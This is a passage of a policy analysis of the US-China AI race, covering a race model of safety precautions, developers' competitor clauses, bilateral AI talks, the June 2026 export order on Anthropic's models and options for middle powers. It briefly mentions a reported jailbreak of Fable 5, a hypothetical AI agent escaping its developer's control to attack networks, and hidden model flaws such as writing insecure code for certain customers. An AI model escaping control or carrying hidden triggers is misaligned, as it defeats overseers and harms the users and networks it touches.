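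Undercutting pays when *s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*. To stay ahead, the leader can therefore take no more precautions than Δ/*e*. Safety can't exceed 1, so

*s* = min(1, Δ/*e*)

This matches the formula in the paper.

Suppose the lead is 0.3 and enmity is 1. The leader can be sure of staying ahead only if its safety level is 0.3 or lower, which leaves at least a 70% risk of disaster. If it chose 0.5, the follower could win with a safety level just under 0.2, and it would prefer a nearly one-in-five chance of success to a rival's victory, which is worth nothing to it. Now suppose the lead is 0.6 and enmity is 0.5. The ratio of lead to enmity is 1.2, so the leader can be completely safe. The follower gets 0.5 by letting the leader win and at most 0.4 by racing.

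| Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |

Doubling the lead and halving the enmity have exactly the same effect.

### Why knowing more can be dangerous

The paper's surprising result is that teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. A high µ means that skill counts for more than risk-taking. With µ = 2 and enmity 1, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

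| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Two teams that know nothing about how strong either one is have an even chance each of winning. If one of them cuts its safety from 1 by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/2. But in the half of cases it would have won anyway, it now runs an extra risk of ε, an expected loss of ε/2. The gain and the loss cancel, so neither team has a reason to cut. But a team that knows it is weak knows it will probably lose unless it gambles. When both teams know they are nearly level, each can see that a small cut would decide the race.

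Secrecy can also make a race much more dangerous when enmity is low and risk-taking matters more than skill. With enmity of 0.1 and µ = 0.5, the two-team risk is 19% if each team knows the other's capability and 70% if each knows only its own. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can make it harder to build trust. Real officials respond less calmly to ignorance than the teams in the model do. In 2024, for example, Michael Kuiken treated uncertainty about China as a reason for an American crash programme.

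American and Chinese developers know a lot about each other's released models, because anyone can test them, but much less about unreleased ones. There are also more than two serious competitors, and the second column of the table shows how much the number of competitors can matter.

### What the model leaves out

Simple models of the AI race assume that it happens once and that the first AI settles everything. Real developers release a new AI system every few months, so a company that skimps on testing can lose customers, and its rivals can respond in the next round. Repeated competition gives cooperation a better chance, but only if no single victory is decisive. Anyone who expects the winner to gain lasting dominance can't rely on a next round.

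Safety is also purely a disadvantage in the model, which is too pessimistic. Amadori and colleagues credit reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's judgements of the models' answers, with making ChatGPT possible. Researchers had developed the method largely to make AI do what people want. In *ai arms race*, a forum discussion of the paper, one reader made a similar point about safety and effectiveness, and another suggested adding a government regulator to the model.

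The model doesn't include teams sharing safety methods, but this is easy to add. Suppose a published method halves the speed a team loses for each unit of safety. A team's score becomes *c* − *s*/2, the follower has to cut its safety by 2Δ to win, and the leader can maintain *s* = 2Δ/*e*. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, the risk falls from 70% to 40%. Sharing safety research can therefore reduce risk as much as doubling the lead, without the leader giving up any capability. However, some safety research also makes models more capable, and sharing it could shrink the lead.

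The follower in the model can't steal or sabotage the leader's work, and neither team can make a binding promise. If both could commit to total safety, the more capable team would still win and nobody would run any risk. But each team would need a way to check the other's promise in order to trust it.

### A bigger lead or less hostility

Leopold Aschenbrenner's plan is to get well ahead and then offer China a deal. In the model's terms, this would first increase Δ and then reduce enmity (*e*). Armstrong and colleagues recommended reducing enmity by building trust between nations, sharing technologies or merging projects.

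The two approaches can work against each other. The derivation uses only the follower's enmity, or how bad an American victory would look from Beijing. Export controls may lengthen the American lead, but they may also persuade Chinese leaders that the United States wants to hold China back. If the lead rises from 0.3 to 0.4 while enmity rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the leader's safety falls from 0.6 to 0.5, which raises the risk from 40% to 50%. Nobody can measure enmity on this scale, so the model can't settle whether the controls have helped, but it does show that a longer lead alone doesn't prove they have.

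Aschenbrenner's offer also comes late. A promise to share the benefits makes the race safer only if the follower believes it while still deciding how many safety precautions to skip.

Competition between American companies also makes it hard to use a national lead for safety. Chinese models may be months behind, but Anthropic and OpenAI are close to each other. If Anthropic delayed a model by three months, it might stay ahead of Moonshot but still lose customers to OpenAI. American companies could use their country's lead for safety only if they slowed down together, which would probably require government action, or at least government permission.

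### Competitor clauses

Leading developers publish safety frameworks, which set out the tests and safeguards a dangerous model needs. Some make these requirements depend on what competitors do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 warned that the company's use of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

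Anthropic went further in February 2026, dropping its 2023 promise to pause unilaterally if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense with competitors racing ahead. The new policy envisaged delaying development if Anthropic's leaders believed both that the company was ahead and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. This closely resembles the model, in which only a team with a lead has room to be careful.

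Politicians reason the same way. Donald Trump said in September 2026 that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Some evidence points the other way. To use its clause, OpenAI has to confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, presumably giving up sales, although OpenAI soon sold a comparable model openly. The White House agreement on outside auditors covers six companies, and a company gives up less by accepting a rule when its main competitors accept it too.

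OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's clauses permit weaker safeguards, but they don't show that either company ever used them, so Anthropic's change is the best evidence that rivalry has loosened a commitment. None of this shows that China is the cause, since the clauses refer to other developers in general and each company's closest competitors are American.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

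The two governments had made some progress before Trump returned to office. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to hold talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva the following May. In November 2024 the two presidents agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

Trump and Xi agreed to a new round of AI safety talks in Beijing in May 2026 (Chow, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, 2026). The first session took place in September as part of a round of trade negotiations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Days later, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the two sides set up a regular dialogue and agreed to open a channel for AI incidents. They also promised to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026).

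The United States and China described the deal differently. The White House said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". The Chinese version, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), refers to an "AI Dialogue" and "AI incidents". They also disagree about global governance of AI. The Chinese foreign ministry wants the United Nations to be the main channel for it, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), while the White House science adviser has ruled out any drift towards global governance.

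The channel can be compared to the Cold War hotline, but most of its details are missing. Stan reports that American officials had proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security, but the White House fact sheet doesn't define an incident. Berkowitz points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that it is also unclear what each side would tell the other. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), public statements in mid-November still had not explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

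On 10 November Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said he expected the United States and China to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day Washington's new limits on renting chips abroad took effect. Afterwards Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same interview he said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. So the administration is trying to widen the lead and calm the relationship at the same time.

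Neither side has explained how the military understanding will work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). Public reports don't make clear whether the round of AI talks due in November took place. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

An incident channel is worth having even if neither government trusts the other. If an AI agent escaped from a Chinese company's control and attacked American networks, a prompt warning could stop Washington from treating it as an act of war. But the governments would use the channel only after something had gone wrong. Exchanging test methods could do more to prevent accidents, because both sides could then make their systems safer with less effort.

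It could also reveal what each side can do. Former American officials told Chow's newspaper that the talks give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. That gives Americans a good reason to attend, but it gives Chinese officials an equally good reason to say little.

### Why promises about AI are hard to check

The Shenzhen understanding would be very hard to verify. An outside observer can see a missile strike but not whether a person or an AI system chose the target. A commander might spend an hour reviewing an AI system's recommendation or approve it in two seconds, and both would count as human involvement. An army could also show inspectors one version of its software and install another the next day.

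Promises about testing are a little easier to check, though more so for the United States than for China. American testers can download and examine Chinese open-weight models without permission, as CAISI has done, but Chinese testers can't download Claude or GPT. Neither government can test models that the other country's companies haven't released, and a full inspection might expose the weights to theft.

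The most developed proposals therefore concentrate on chips. Yonadav Shavit suggested in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) that AI chips should occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they are working on. The developer would hand over a record of its training run, and inspectors would check that the snapshots fitted it. They wouldn't need to look at every chip. If they picked one in 2,000 at random, their chance of including at least one chip from a run on 10,000 would be

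1 − (1 − 1/2,000)^10,000 ≈ 99.3%

This works only if the inspectors know where all the chips are. Even by Epoch AI's lowest estimate, the computing power smuggled into China would be enough for 29 clusters of 10,000 H100s. China would have to declare these chips to the United States, which considers them illegal and could use the list to plan sabotage or its next round of restrictions. A limit on training compute would also weaken over time, as developers learned to get more from the same number of operations.

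### Research ties

Scientists in the two countries can also keep in touch by working together and reading each other's papers. In *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026) studied nearly two million AI papers published between 1990 and 2021 to see whether each pair of countries collaborated more or less than their totals would predict. In 2021, for example, France co-wrote 198 papers with Italy and only 52 with Tunisia, but those 52 made up a much larger share of Tunisia's international work than the 198 did of Italy's. The researchers compared the real links with randomised networks that roughly preserved each country's totals.

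American and Chinese researchers wrote more papers together and cited each other more often. But from 2000 to 2021 both joint papers and citations fell increasingly short of the number expected in a randomised network. The pattern held under two other methods of randomising the network.

The divergence began long before ChatGPT or the 2022 chip controls, so recent talk of an AI race can't have started it. The China Initiative, under which the United States investigated Chinese researchers from 2018 to 2022, may have made it worse. The study doesn't cover what has happened since 2021, and it looks at AI research in general rather than safety. But many researchers in each country had worked with people in the other, and experts who know each other's work would help any serious attempt at shared testing.

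Britain and Germany grew closer to the United States and further from China, while South Korea did the opposite. France, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Japan and Israel strengthened their ties with both. Gallo and colleagues think countries in that position could keep knowledge moving between the two.

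## How the United States and China control other countries' access to AI

Middle powers can do research with both the United States and China, but neither country has to let them use the resulting models. Access can also end quickly, as it did in June 2026 when the US government barred all foreigners from Anthropic's two most capable models.

### The order of 12 June

From April, Anthropic offered its Mythos models only to selected organisations, which used them to find and fix software flaws under a scheme called Project Glasswing. By early June it was widening access. It offered the European Union access after weeks of negotiation, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), and on 9 June it released Fable 5 to the public. Fable 5 is in the same class as Mythos 5 but has safeguards meant to prevent its use for hacking.

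Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The company had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models kept running, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

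On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter allowing more than 100 companies and institutions to use Mythos 5 again, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026). All were American, though their foreign employees could also use the model. Fable 5 remained unavailable.

Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Foreign organisations still had to wait for Mythos 5. Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* that it was working with the government to extend access to partners abroad.

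As conditions of the settlement, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for future models, and report malicious activity. The Commerce Department "reserves the right to reevaluate" its decision if Anthropic falls short, according to the letter Frenkel and Swanson quoted in The New York Times.

### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department privately tell a single company that it needs an export licence. The requirement takes effect at once, without public consultation. The department had often sent such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, as Just Security explains, but had never used one to control access to an AI model.

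The letter cited two powers. One, from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used this power before, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The other allows the department to require a licence when technology might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds no precedent for using these grounds against all foreigners.

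It is also doubtful that using a model remotely counts as exporting it. Under American law, someone who hands controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States has exported it. But a Fable 5 user receives only the model's answers, while its weights stay on the company's servers. The department itself had long advised that using software remotely, like renting computing power, was not an export.

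The government could reply that foreign users might distil the model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* answers by comparing the model to ordinary software. A company can give a foreigner in the United States the machine-readable version of a program without exporting anything, even though a patient engineer could reconstruct the source code from it. By the same logic, a conversation with a model wouldn't count as an export merely because the model could be distilled.

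Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, offers the government a better argument. Export law defines technology as information needed to develop or use a controlled item, so instructions for a cyberattack might qualify even if the model itself doesn't. This argument would justify blocking dangerous answers. To justify blocking all foreign access to the model, the government would also have to show that Anthropic's filters didn't work.

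Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. A week later the department lifted the controls.

### The disputed reasons

In his letter, Lutnick said the models might reach military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern. Officials told reporters of a more specific concern, that another company, reportedly Amazon, had found a "jailbreak", a way around Fable 5's safeguards. One official said the administration had asked Anthropic to pause the models, without success, according to Axios' *Scoop*. The official wanted them locked down until the government had strengthened its own systems, perhaps within a few weeks. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon".

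Anthropic thought this was wildly exaggerated. It said the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws, and that it had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find without a jailbreak. The government had also tested Fable 5 before its release, and a person close to the company told Reuters that officials had approved it. Christakis's *The Anthropic episode* cites a New York Times report that some of the officials involved later considered the document behind the alarm misleading.

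Some people suspected that a grudge was behind the June order. The Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic for refusing to allow certain military uses of Claude, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. Froman's *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* mentions another theory, that Anthropic had given a South Korean telecommunications company a powerful version of the model without White House permission.

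Albergotti (2026), in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*, suggested distinguishing policy from retribution by checking whether other laboratories faced the same restrictions. OpenAI soon faced milder ones. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners at the government's request, and it waited until July for approval of a general release. This makes it unlikely that retribution was the only motive for restricting Anthropic. The government gave Anthropic an order rather than a request, but says Anthropic had already refused a request. The security concern was probably real, though the quarrel probably made matters worse for Anthropic.

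### How allies reacted

The European Union lost access to Mythos days after Anthropic offered it. French politicians from opposing parties were furious. Jordan Bardella, on the far right, urged support for Mistral, and Jean-Luc Mélenchon, on the left, spoke of "a digital colony of the U.S." The German broadcaster DW reported that more than 170 technology executives signed an open letter warning that the order deprived defenders of their strongest tools.

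The G7 met in Evian, France, the following week. Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026) reported that Emmanuel Macron planned to push for European access. Lutnick heard a proposal for a "trusted partners" scheme that would let allied countries or companies use the best American models, according to The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a 'trusted partners' route to America's top AI models*. In The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026), Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, argued that it is in both Europe's and America's interest that their companies can safely use the best models, because the two already rely on each other's technology and have interconnected financial systems. This is a good argument for sharing models that find software flaws, since a successful attack on a European bank could also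 hurt American ones.

Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, said trusted partners should help set common standards "rather than having something that gets imposed", according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*.

In Britain, a group of companies including BAE Systems announced plans for a "fully sovereign frontier AI model", and the European Commission also has plans for home-grown AI. In *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, the London defence think tank RUSI doubts that such projects will bring real independence.

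### Access in December 2026

The June order is no longer in force, but the US government still has a large say in who gets the most capable American models first, mainly through requests and a framework it has not published.

An executive order of 2 June invited developers to show the government their most capable models up to 30 days before release, and to agree with officials on "trusted partners" for early access. The order ruled out mandatory licensing. Officials reportedly finished the detailed framework in early August but kept it secret. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the arrangement voluntary "in name only". The centre often criticises Trump, but Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, described the arrangement similarly to Congress in July. He said that if companies didn't follow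 the voluntary route, his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models", according to S&P Global (2026).

In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. One official said this was "because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations and did not give it to the British institute. The institute did receive OpenAI's models and published its tests of GPT-6.2 Astra on 1 December, so American priority can mean a delay rather than exclusion. In October, outsiders still didn't know whether the framework forbids sharing models with foreign governments, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

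The chip rule of 19 November formally abolished the export category for model weights, which the Biden administration had created and the Trump administration had never enforced, as Morrison Foerster explain. Officials can restrict rented computing power by licensing the chips, but they have no similar object to license when customers use a model over the internet. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January that would extend export controls to remote access. Unless it becomes law, the department would probably need another letter, on the same doubtful legal basis, to cut off foreign users again.

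### Pax Silica

Washington also leads a supply-chain coalition, Pax Silica, which covers minerals, semiconductors, computing power, infrastructure and models. Brookings counted 24 signatories by September 2026, including Japan, South Korea and the European Union. The EU signed in late June, while Washington was still restricting Europe's access to Mythos. France had initially opposed joining. A.J. Bhadelia of the Canadian developer Cohere told Axios that governments had decided to work with the American system where possible and "build around what we can't".

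Countries that sign the Pax Silica declaration can gain protection against Chinese pressure and closer cooperation on chips, energy and minerals. A draft State Department letter, which Reuters reported on 14 August, is the best evidence of what Washington expects in return. The letter is addressed to the 35 signatories of a broader American statement on AI, issued in June. It describes the Pax Silica declaration as a commitment rather than a subscription, and says that countries that sign the declaration can't also belong to "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own".

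The draft is undated, and Reuters couldn't establish whether the department would send it. The department declined to comment. The draft therefore shows what some officials wanted, but no country is known to have accepted its terms.

The draft doesn't name China, so its wording could also cover a joint project by Europe, Japan and South Korea to train their own models. Brookings thinks this possibility should worry those governments more than the choice between Washington and Beijing. If they started one, Brookings expects Washington might threaten to put conditions on chip licences, tighten the terms of cloud contracts or apply pressure through defence ties.

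### China's organisation, and Kazakhstan

The draft's immediate target was the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July 2026 with 29 founding members. Li Qiang, the Chinese premier, had proposed it in Shanghai a year earlier. Beijing can use the organisation to pursue Xi Jinping's promise to share the benefits of AI with poorer countries. Countries can use Chinese open-weight models without joining, so membership probably matters more for rules and standards, which Beijing would like to discuss in a body that Washington doesn't lead.

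Kazakhstan joined the Chinese organisation and also signed Pax Silica. It borders China and exports minerals, so it has good reasons to stay friendly with both powers. If Washington enforced the draft letter's terms, Kazakhstan would have to choose between them.

### Free models, cheap machines and rare earths

China's influence on other countries' AI depends heavily on price. A government can download a Chinese model nearly as good as the leading ones for almost nothing, so it is hard to justify spending large sums to train a similar one. Singapore's national programme builds on Alibaba's Qwen, and Huawei markets DeepSeek's models to customers in Africa and Latin America, according to RUSI. Lawfare reports that Chinese open-weight models rose from less than 2% of traffic on OpenRouter in late 2024 to about 61% of use among the platform's top models in 2026. The 2026 figure probably overstates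 their share elsewhere, because OpenRouter's users can easily switch to a cheaper model.

Washington's new testing framework does not cover open models, and it relies on cooperation that the US government is unlikely to get from Chinese companies, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

China is less able to supply cheap data centres, because Huawei makes too few chips even for Chinese developers. It has more to offer in factory equipment. China accounted for 54% of the world's industrial-robot installations in 2024, and Brookings warns middle powers against competing with it on scale or price. A factory that buys Chinese robots may need parts and software updates from the same supplier for years. Brookings thinks regulators may refuse Chinese control systems for power grids, hospitals and railways, regardless of price.

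Rare earths give Beijing a more direct form of pressure. These metals go into the strong magnets used in electric motors, including those in robots, and China dominates their processing. Froman compares American control of frontier models with China's control of magnets. Beijing's restrictions on vital materials had already helped persuade Washington to allow sales of Nvidia's H20 chip again in 2025. A middle power would have less to bargain with, and it can't copy magnets the way it can copy a downloaded model.

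### Dependence on an open-weight model

How much control a foreign government has over a country's AI depends on where the model runs.

| How a country uses the model | Can a foreign government cut it off? | What the country still needs from abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Closed American model, through the developer's service | Yes, within hours | The whole service |
| Chinese model, through the developer's service | Yes | The whole service |
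| Chinese open-weight model, in an American company's cloud | Not the model, but possibly the cloud | Computing power and new versions |
| Chinese open-weight model, on the country's own computers | No | Replacement chips and new versions |

If Singapore runs Qwen on its own computers, the model will keep working whatever Beijing decides. Alibaba doesn't receive the questions people ask the model, and Singapore's engineers can retrain it on local languages or laws. If they later want to change models, they can reuse most of their training data. Singapore therefore depends on Alibaba much less than it would on the supplier of a closed model.

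A country that relies on Chinese models still needs somebody to make the next version, and Beijing has already considered limiting foreign access to China's best models. If new versions stopped arriving when the country's model was four months behind the frontier, that model could at first handle tasks half as long as the best models could, assuming the length of task the best models can handle keeps doubling every four months. A year later, it could handle tasks only one-sixteenth as long. That gap might hardly matter for translating documents, but it could matter a great deal for defending a bank against the newest hacking models.

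A government also has to trust what the developer put into the model, even if it runs the model in its own country. Chinese companies usually publish the weights but not the full training data. Testers can fairly easily tell whether a model avoids subjects that Beijing censors, but they have a much harder time ruling out a hidden flaw that appears only in rare circumstances, such as writing insecure code for one kind of customer.

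Switching to a Chinese model usually doesn't end a country's dependence on American chips. A country that replaces Claude with Kimi but runs it on Nvidia processors depends less on Anthropic, but it still relies on Washington for the next shipment of hardware. Even so, a downloaded Chinese model is a useful reserve for a government that mainly fears a sudden cut-off, because it can keep using an American model every day and have the Chinese one ready.

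### Coercion, security policy or improvisation?

The June order looks improvised. Weeks earlier, Trump had delayed an executive order on reporting advanced models because he didn't want to threaten America's lead over China. He then signed one that ruled out mandatory licensing, but ten days later the Commerce Department required licences for two models, as Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) recounts. Kessler told Congress that there had been no interagency review. The order also undercut Washington's campaign to get the world to adopt American AI, which is the main complaint in Brookings' *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes*.

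In the autumn, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described continuing uncertainty over the trusted-partner programme. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November chip rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), although the bureau is responsible for such rules.

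Washington also had an ordinary security motive. A government that learns of a model able to break into networks has good reason to repair its own systems before others get the same tool, and testing models in the United States first fits this motive well. But nationality is a poor measure of danger. The June order barred a Canadian protecting a hospital from using Fable 5, but not an American criminal. A former US official called it "absurd" that Washington allowed exports of advanced chips to China while denying a leading model to Canadians living in America.

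Christakis makes a persuasive case that the purpose of withholding access in June was not to coerce other governments. The administration first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models from everyone, including Americans. When that failed, officials had no quick legal way to stop Americans from using an American model at home, so they used a law that applies only to foreigners. They also made no known demand of any ally. In the 1990s, US controls on strong encryption similarly restricted its export but not its use inside the United States.

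China's restrictions on vital materials fit the definition of coercion much better, since they helped Beijing win a concession on chips. Beijing doesn't appear to have used its open models for coercion, which would be difficult once people had downloaded them.

Allies still have reason to worry about the American power, because officials who adopted it in a hurry can later use it for a different purpose. The draft letter on Pax Silica came closer to coercion than the June order did, but it didn't openly threaten to cut off anyone's chips or models. It would be coercion if Washington told Kazakhstan to leave the Chinese organisation or lose access to American AI.

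## The strategies proposed for middle powers

Kazakhstan responded to the rivalry by joining both powers' organisations. France has backed a national model developer, the United Arab Emirates hosts American data centres, and Japan has chosen a group of companies to build AI for its factories and robots. Four frameworks published in 2026 propose ways to decide which approach suits each country.

### Four frameworks

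According to Chatham House, a middle power can specialise in a part of the supply chain that others need, align with one of the two leaders, share costs and decisions with similar countries, or hedge by combining technology from several suppliers. A state under acute military threat has good reason to align, whereas hedging suits a state with skilled engineers and no urgent need for protection. Chatham House concludes that none of the four strategies guarantees full sovereignty.

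Brookings proposes that a country choose its strategy separately for each layer of the AI stack, an approach it calls "modular sovereignty". Governments would pool work that needs scale, such as large training runs, computing power and testing. Each would control its own applications and decide where to use them. They would still buy American chips and use cheap Chinese models, but would keep enough alternatives that losing one supplier wouldn't force them into political concessions.

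Leicht and Ball want middle powers to concentrate on adapting AI to their own needs. They say this requires a country to secure lasting access to imported models, reform its public services so they can use them, and find a bottleneck in the AI economy worth owning. The country also has to support its citizens if income moves from wages to capital and from its own economy to the countries that build AI. Providing this support may be the hardest part, because the United States can tax Anthropic's and OpenAI's profits far more easily than France or South Korea can.

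Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, is more hopeful about diplomacy. Tran studies South Korea, Singapore and India as "technological swing states", meaning middle powers with technical capacity and room to manoeuvre. Nobody can fully explain how a large model reaches its answers, so trust in it has to come from tests, audits and certificates. The United States and China can't easily verify each other's claims, so a technically competent third country could do it for them. Tran describes three strategies: delaying commitments while the technology and rules are uncertain, aligning with a power on some matters but not others, and helping rival systems of rules work together.

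The two powers would have to admit the third country's inspectors. The US government already wants to test new American models before Britain does, so it is unlikely to give Singapore or India earlier access.

### Building a national model

No foreign government can withdraw a model that a domestic company owns and runs on its own computers. A national developer also gives researchers a reason to stay in the country. France's Mistral is the best-known European attempt to build one. *Mistral AI raises record €3 billion in Samsung-led funding round* (Mealha, 2026) reports that the September round nearly doubled the company's valuation, to more than €21 billion. Mistral is spending €4 billion on data centres in France and elsewhere in Europe, and more than 125 companies in 20 countries use its technology.

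These sums are large for Europe, but Anthropic had already raised about $100 billion in 2026, nearly thirty times Mistral's round, according to The French Tech Journal (2026). Mistral also depends on foreign companies. Nvidia and Microsoft own shares in it, and its data centre near Paris is designed for 13,800 Nvidia processors, according to CRN's *Mistral AI Raises $830M For Nvidia Data Center With 13,800 GPUs*. Brookings notes that Mistral now also sells regional computing capacity and hosts other developers' models, and takes this as a sign of how hard it is for a single European company to survive on its own models.

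Leicht (2026) argues in *The Moonshot* that a company a few months behind the leaders wouldn't solve the problem that justified its cost, whether or not Washington shares the best models. If Washington keeps them to itself, the company can't observe or distil them, and a second-rate model won't protect a country from whoever has the best one. If Washington keeps selling them, a country would do better to buy them and spend its money on using them well.

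The argument doesn't account for short interruptions. The controls of June 2026 lasted 18 days, and a model several months behind the frontier would have kept a ministry working through them. A free Chinese model could do the same job, but not for an army or intelligence service that doesn't trust it. Leicht accepts that followers have such uses and is happy for governments to encourage them through ordinary economic policy, but he objects to treating them as a route to sovereignty.

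In *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, Leicht worries that governments will force people to use domestic AI models, and that this protection could spread. A government first tells its own departments to buy domestic models, then discourages companies from using American ones. Those companies then have worse tools than their foreign competitors, so they need protection too. Taiwan and South Korea once sheltered young industries and later returned to world markets, but they were growing faster than the countries they were catching up with. Ageing European economies would be attempting this while the rest of the world advanced faster than they did.

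### The price of a frontier model

Leicht has also costed the alternative, a coalition of democracies that builds a model as good as America's:

| Item | Estimated cost over four years |
|---|---|
| About 3 million Nvidia Blackwell-class chips in secure data centres | $275–300 billion |
| Subsidies and payments to limit domestic opposition | $80 billion |
| Staff | $65 billion |
| Buying existing AI companies | $25 billion |
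| Renting computing power until the data centres open | $25 billion |
| Electricity and grid improvements | $13 billion |
| American coding agents for the first 18 months | $3 billion |

The total is about $500 billion. Leicht says his figures for chips could be far off, but thinks they are the right order of magnitude. The staff budget includes about 150 senior researchers at $5–8 million a year each, because the project would have to hire them away from American laboratories and couldn't offer shares likely to make them rich.

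The governments could afford this, but Leicht doesn't expect them to pay. He told the interviewer Tom Reed in *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* (2026) that probably no treasury would happily buy its share of such a speculative venture. He expects each six months of delay to add about $100 billion to the cost. guywj admires the essay in *The Future's Not Set* but worries that it could become a case for doing nothing, since it dismisses every cheaper project and then concludes that the expensive one won't happen.

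Even with enough money, the project would at first depend on the United States. Its founders would need the US government's permission to buy three million American chips, and they would probably need American coding agents to work at a competitive speed. To keep access to both, they would need to have something essential to the United States.

### Specialising in something others need

The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, the most advanced kind. A country with a company like this earns money whichever developer has the best model, and it has a way to resist pressure.

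The income from such positions is rising. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* reports that AI processors used 9% of TSMC's 3-nanometre output in 2025 and are forecast to use 60% in 2026 and 90% in 2027. Customers can switch between AI models fairly easily, but a newcomer can't quickly match Nvidia's multi-year contracts with TSMC and the memory makers, so much of the profit goes to hardware makers. In 2025, ASML also led a €1.7 billion investment in the model developer Mistral.

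A country that restricts exports its customers depend on gives them a reason to replace it as a supplier. *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Liu, 2026) recounts that Japan restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea in 2019, and Korea responded by developing its own suppliers. The Netherlands also can't always decide alone who buys its chipmaking equipment, because American rules cover some equipment that foreign companies build with American technology.

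Lithography machines are much harder to copy than chemicals, and Epoch AI doesn't expect China to make the most advanced ones before 2030, which gives the Dutch several years of leverage. Leicht would use that leverage only defensively. If Washington blocked chip sales to an allied AI project, the allies would restrict the machines and materials that American chipmakers need. Those restrictions would hurt Nvidia directly, so he expects the company to lobby for the sales to continue.

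This could work because Washington would only have to leave an existing trade alone. But the Netherlands would be risking its most valuable technology company, and its security ties with the United States, for a project in which it was one of many partners. Liu prefers to spread the dependence more evenly, through small groups of countries that trust one another and each supply a different part. She gives the example of optical components for AI chips, where French, Israeli, American and Swedish companies each specialise in a different stage.

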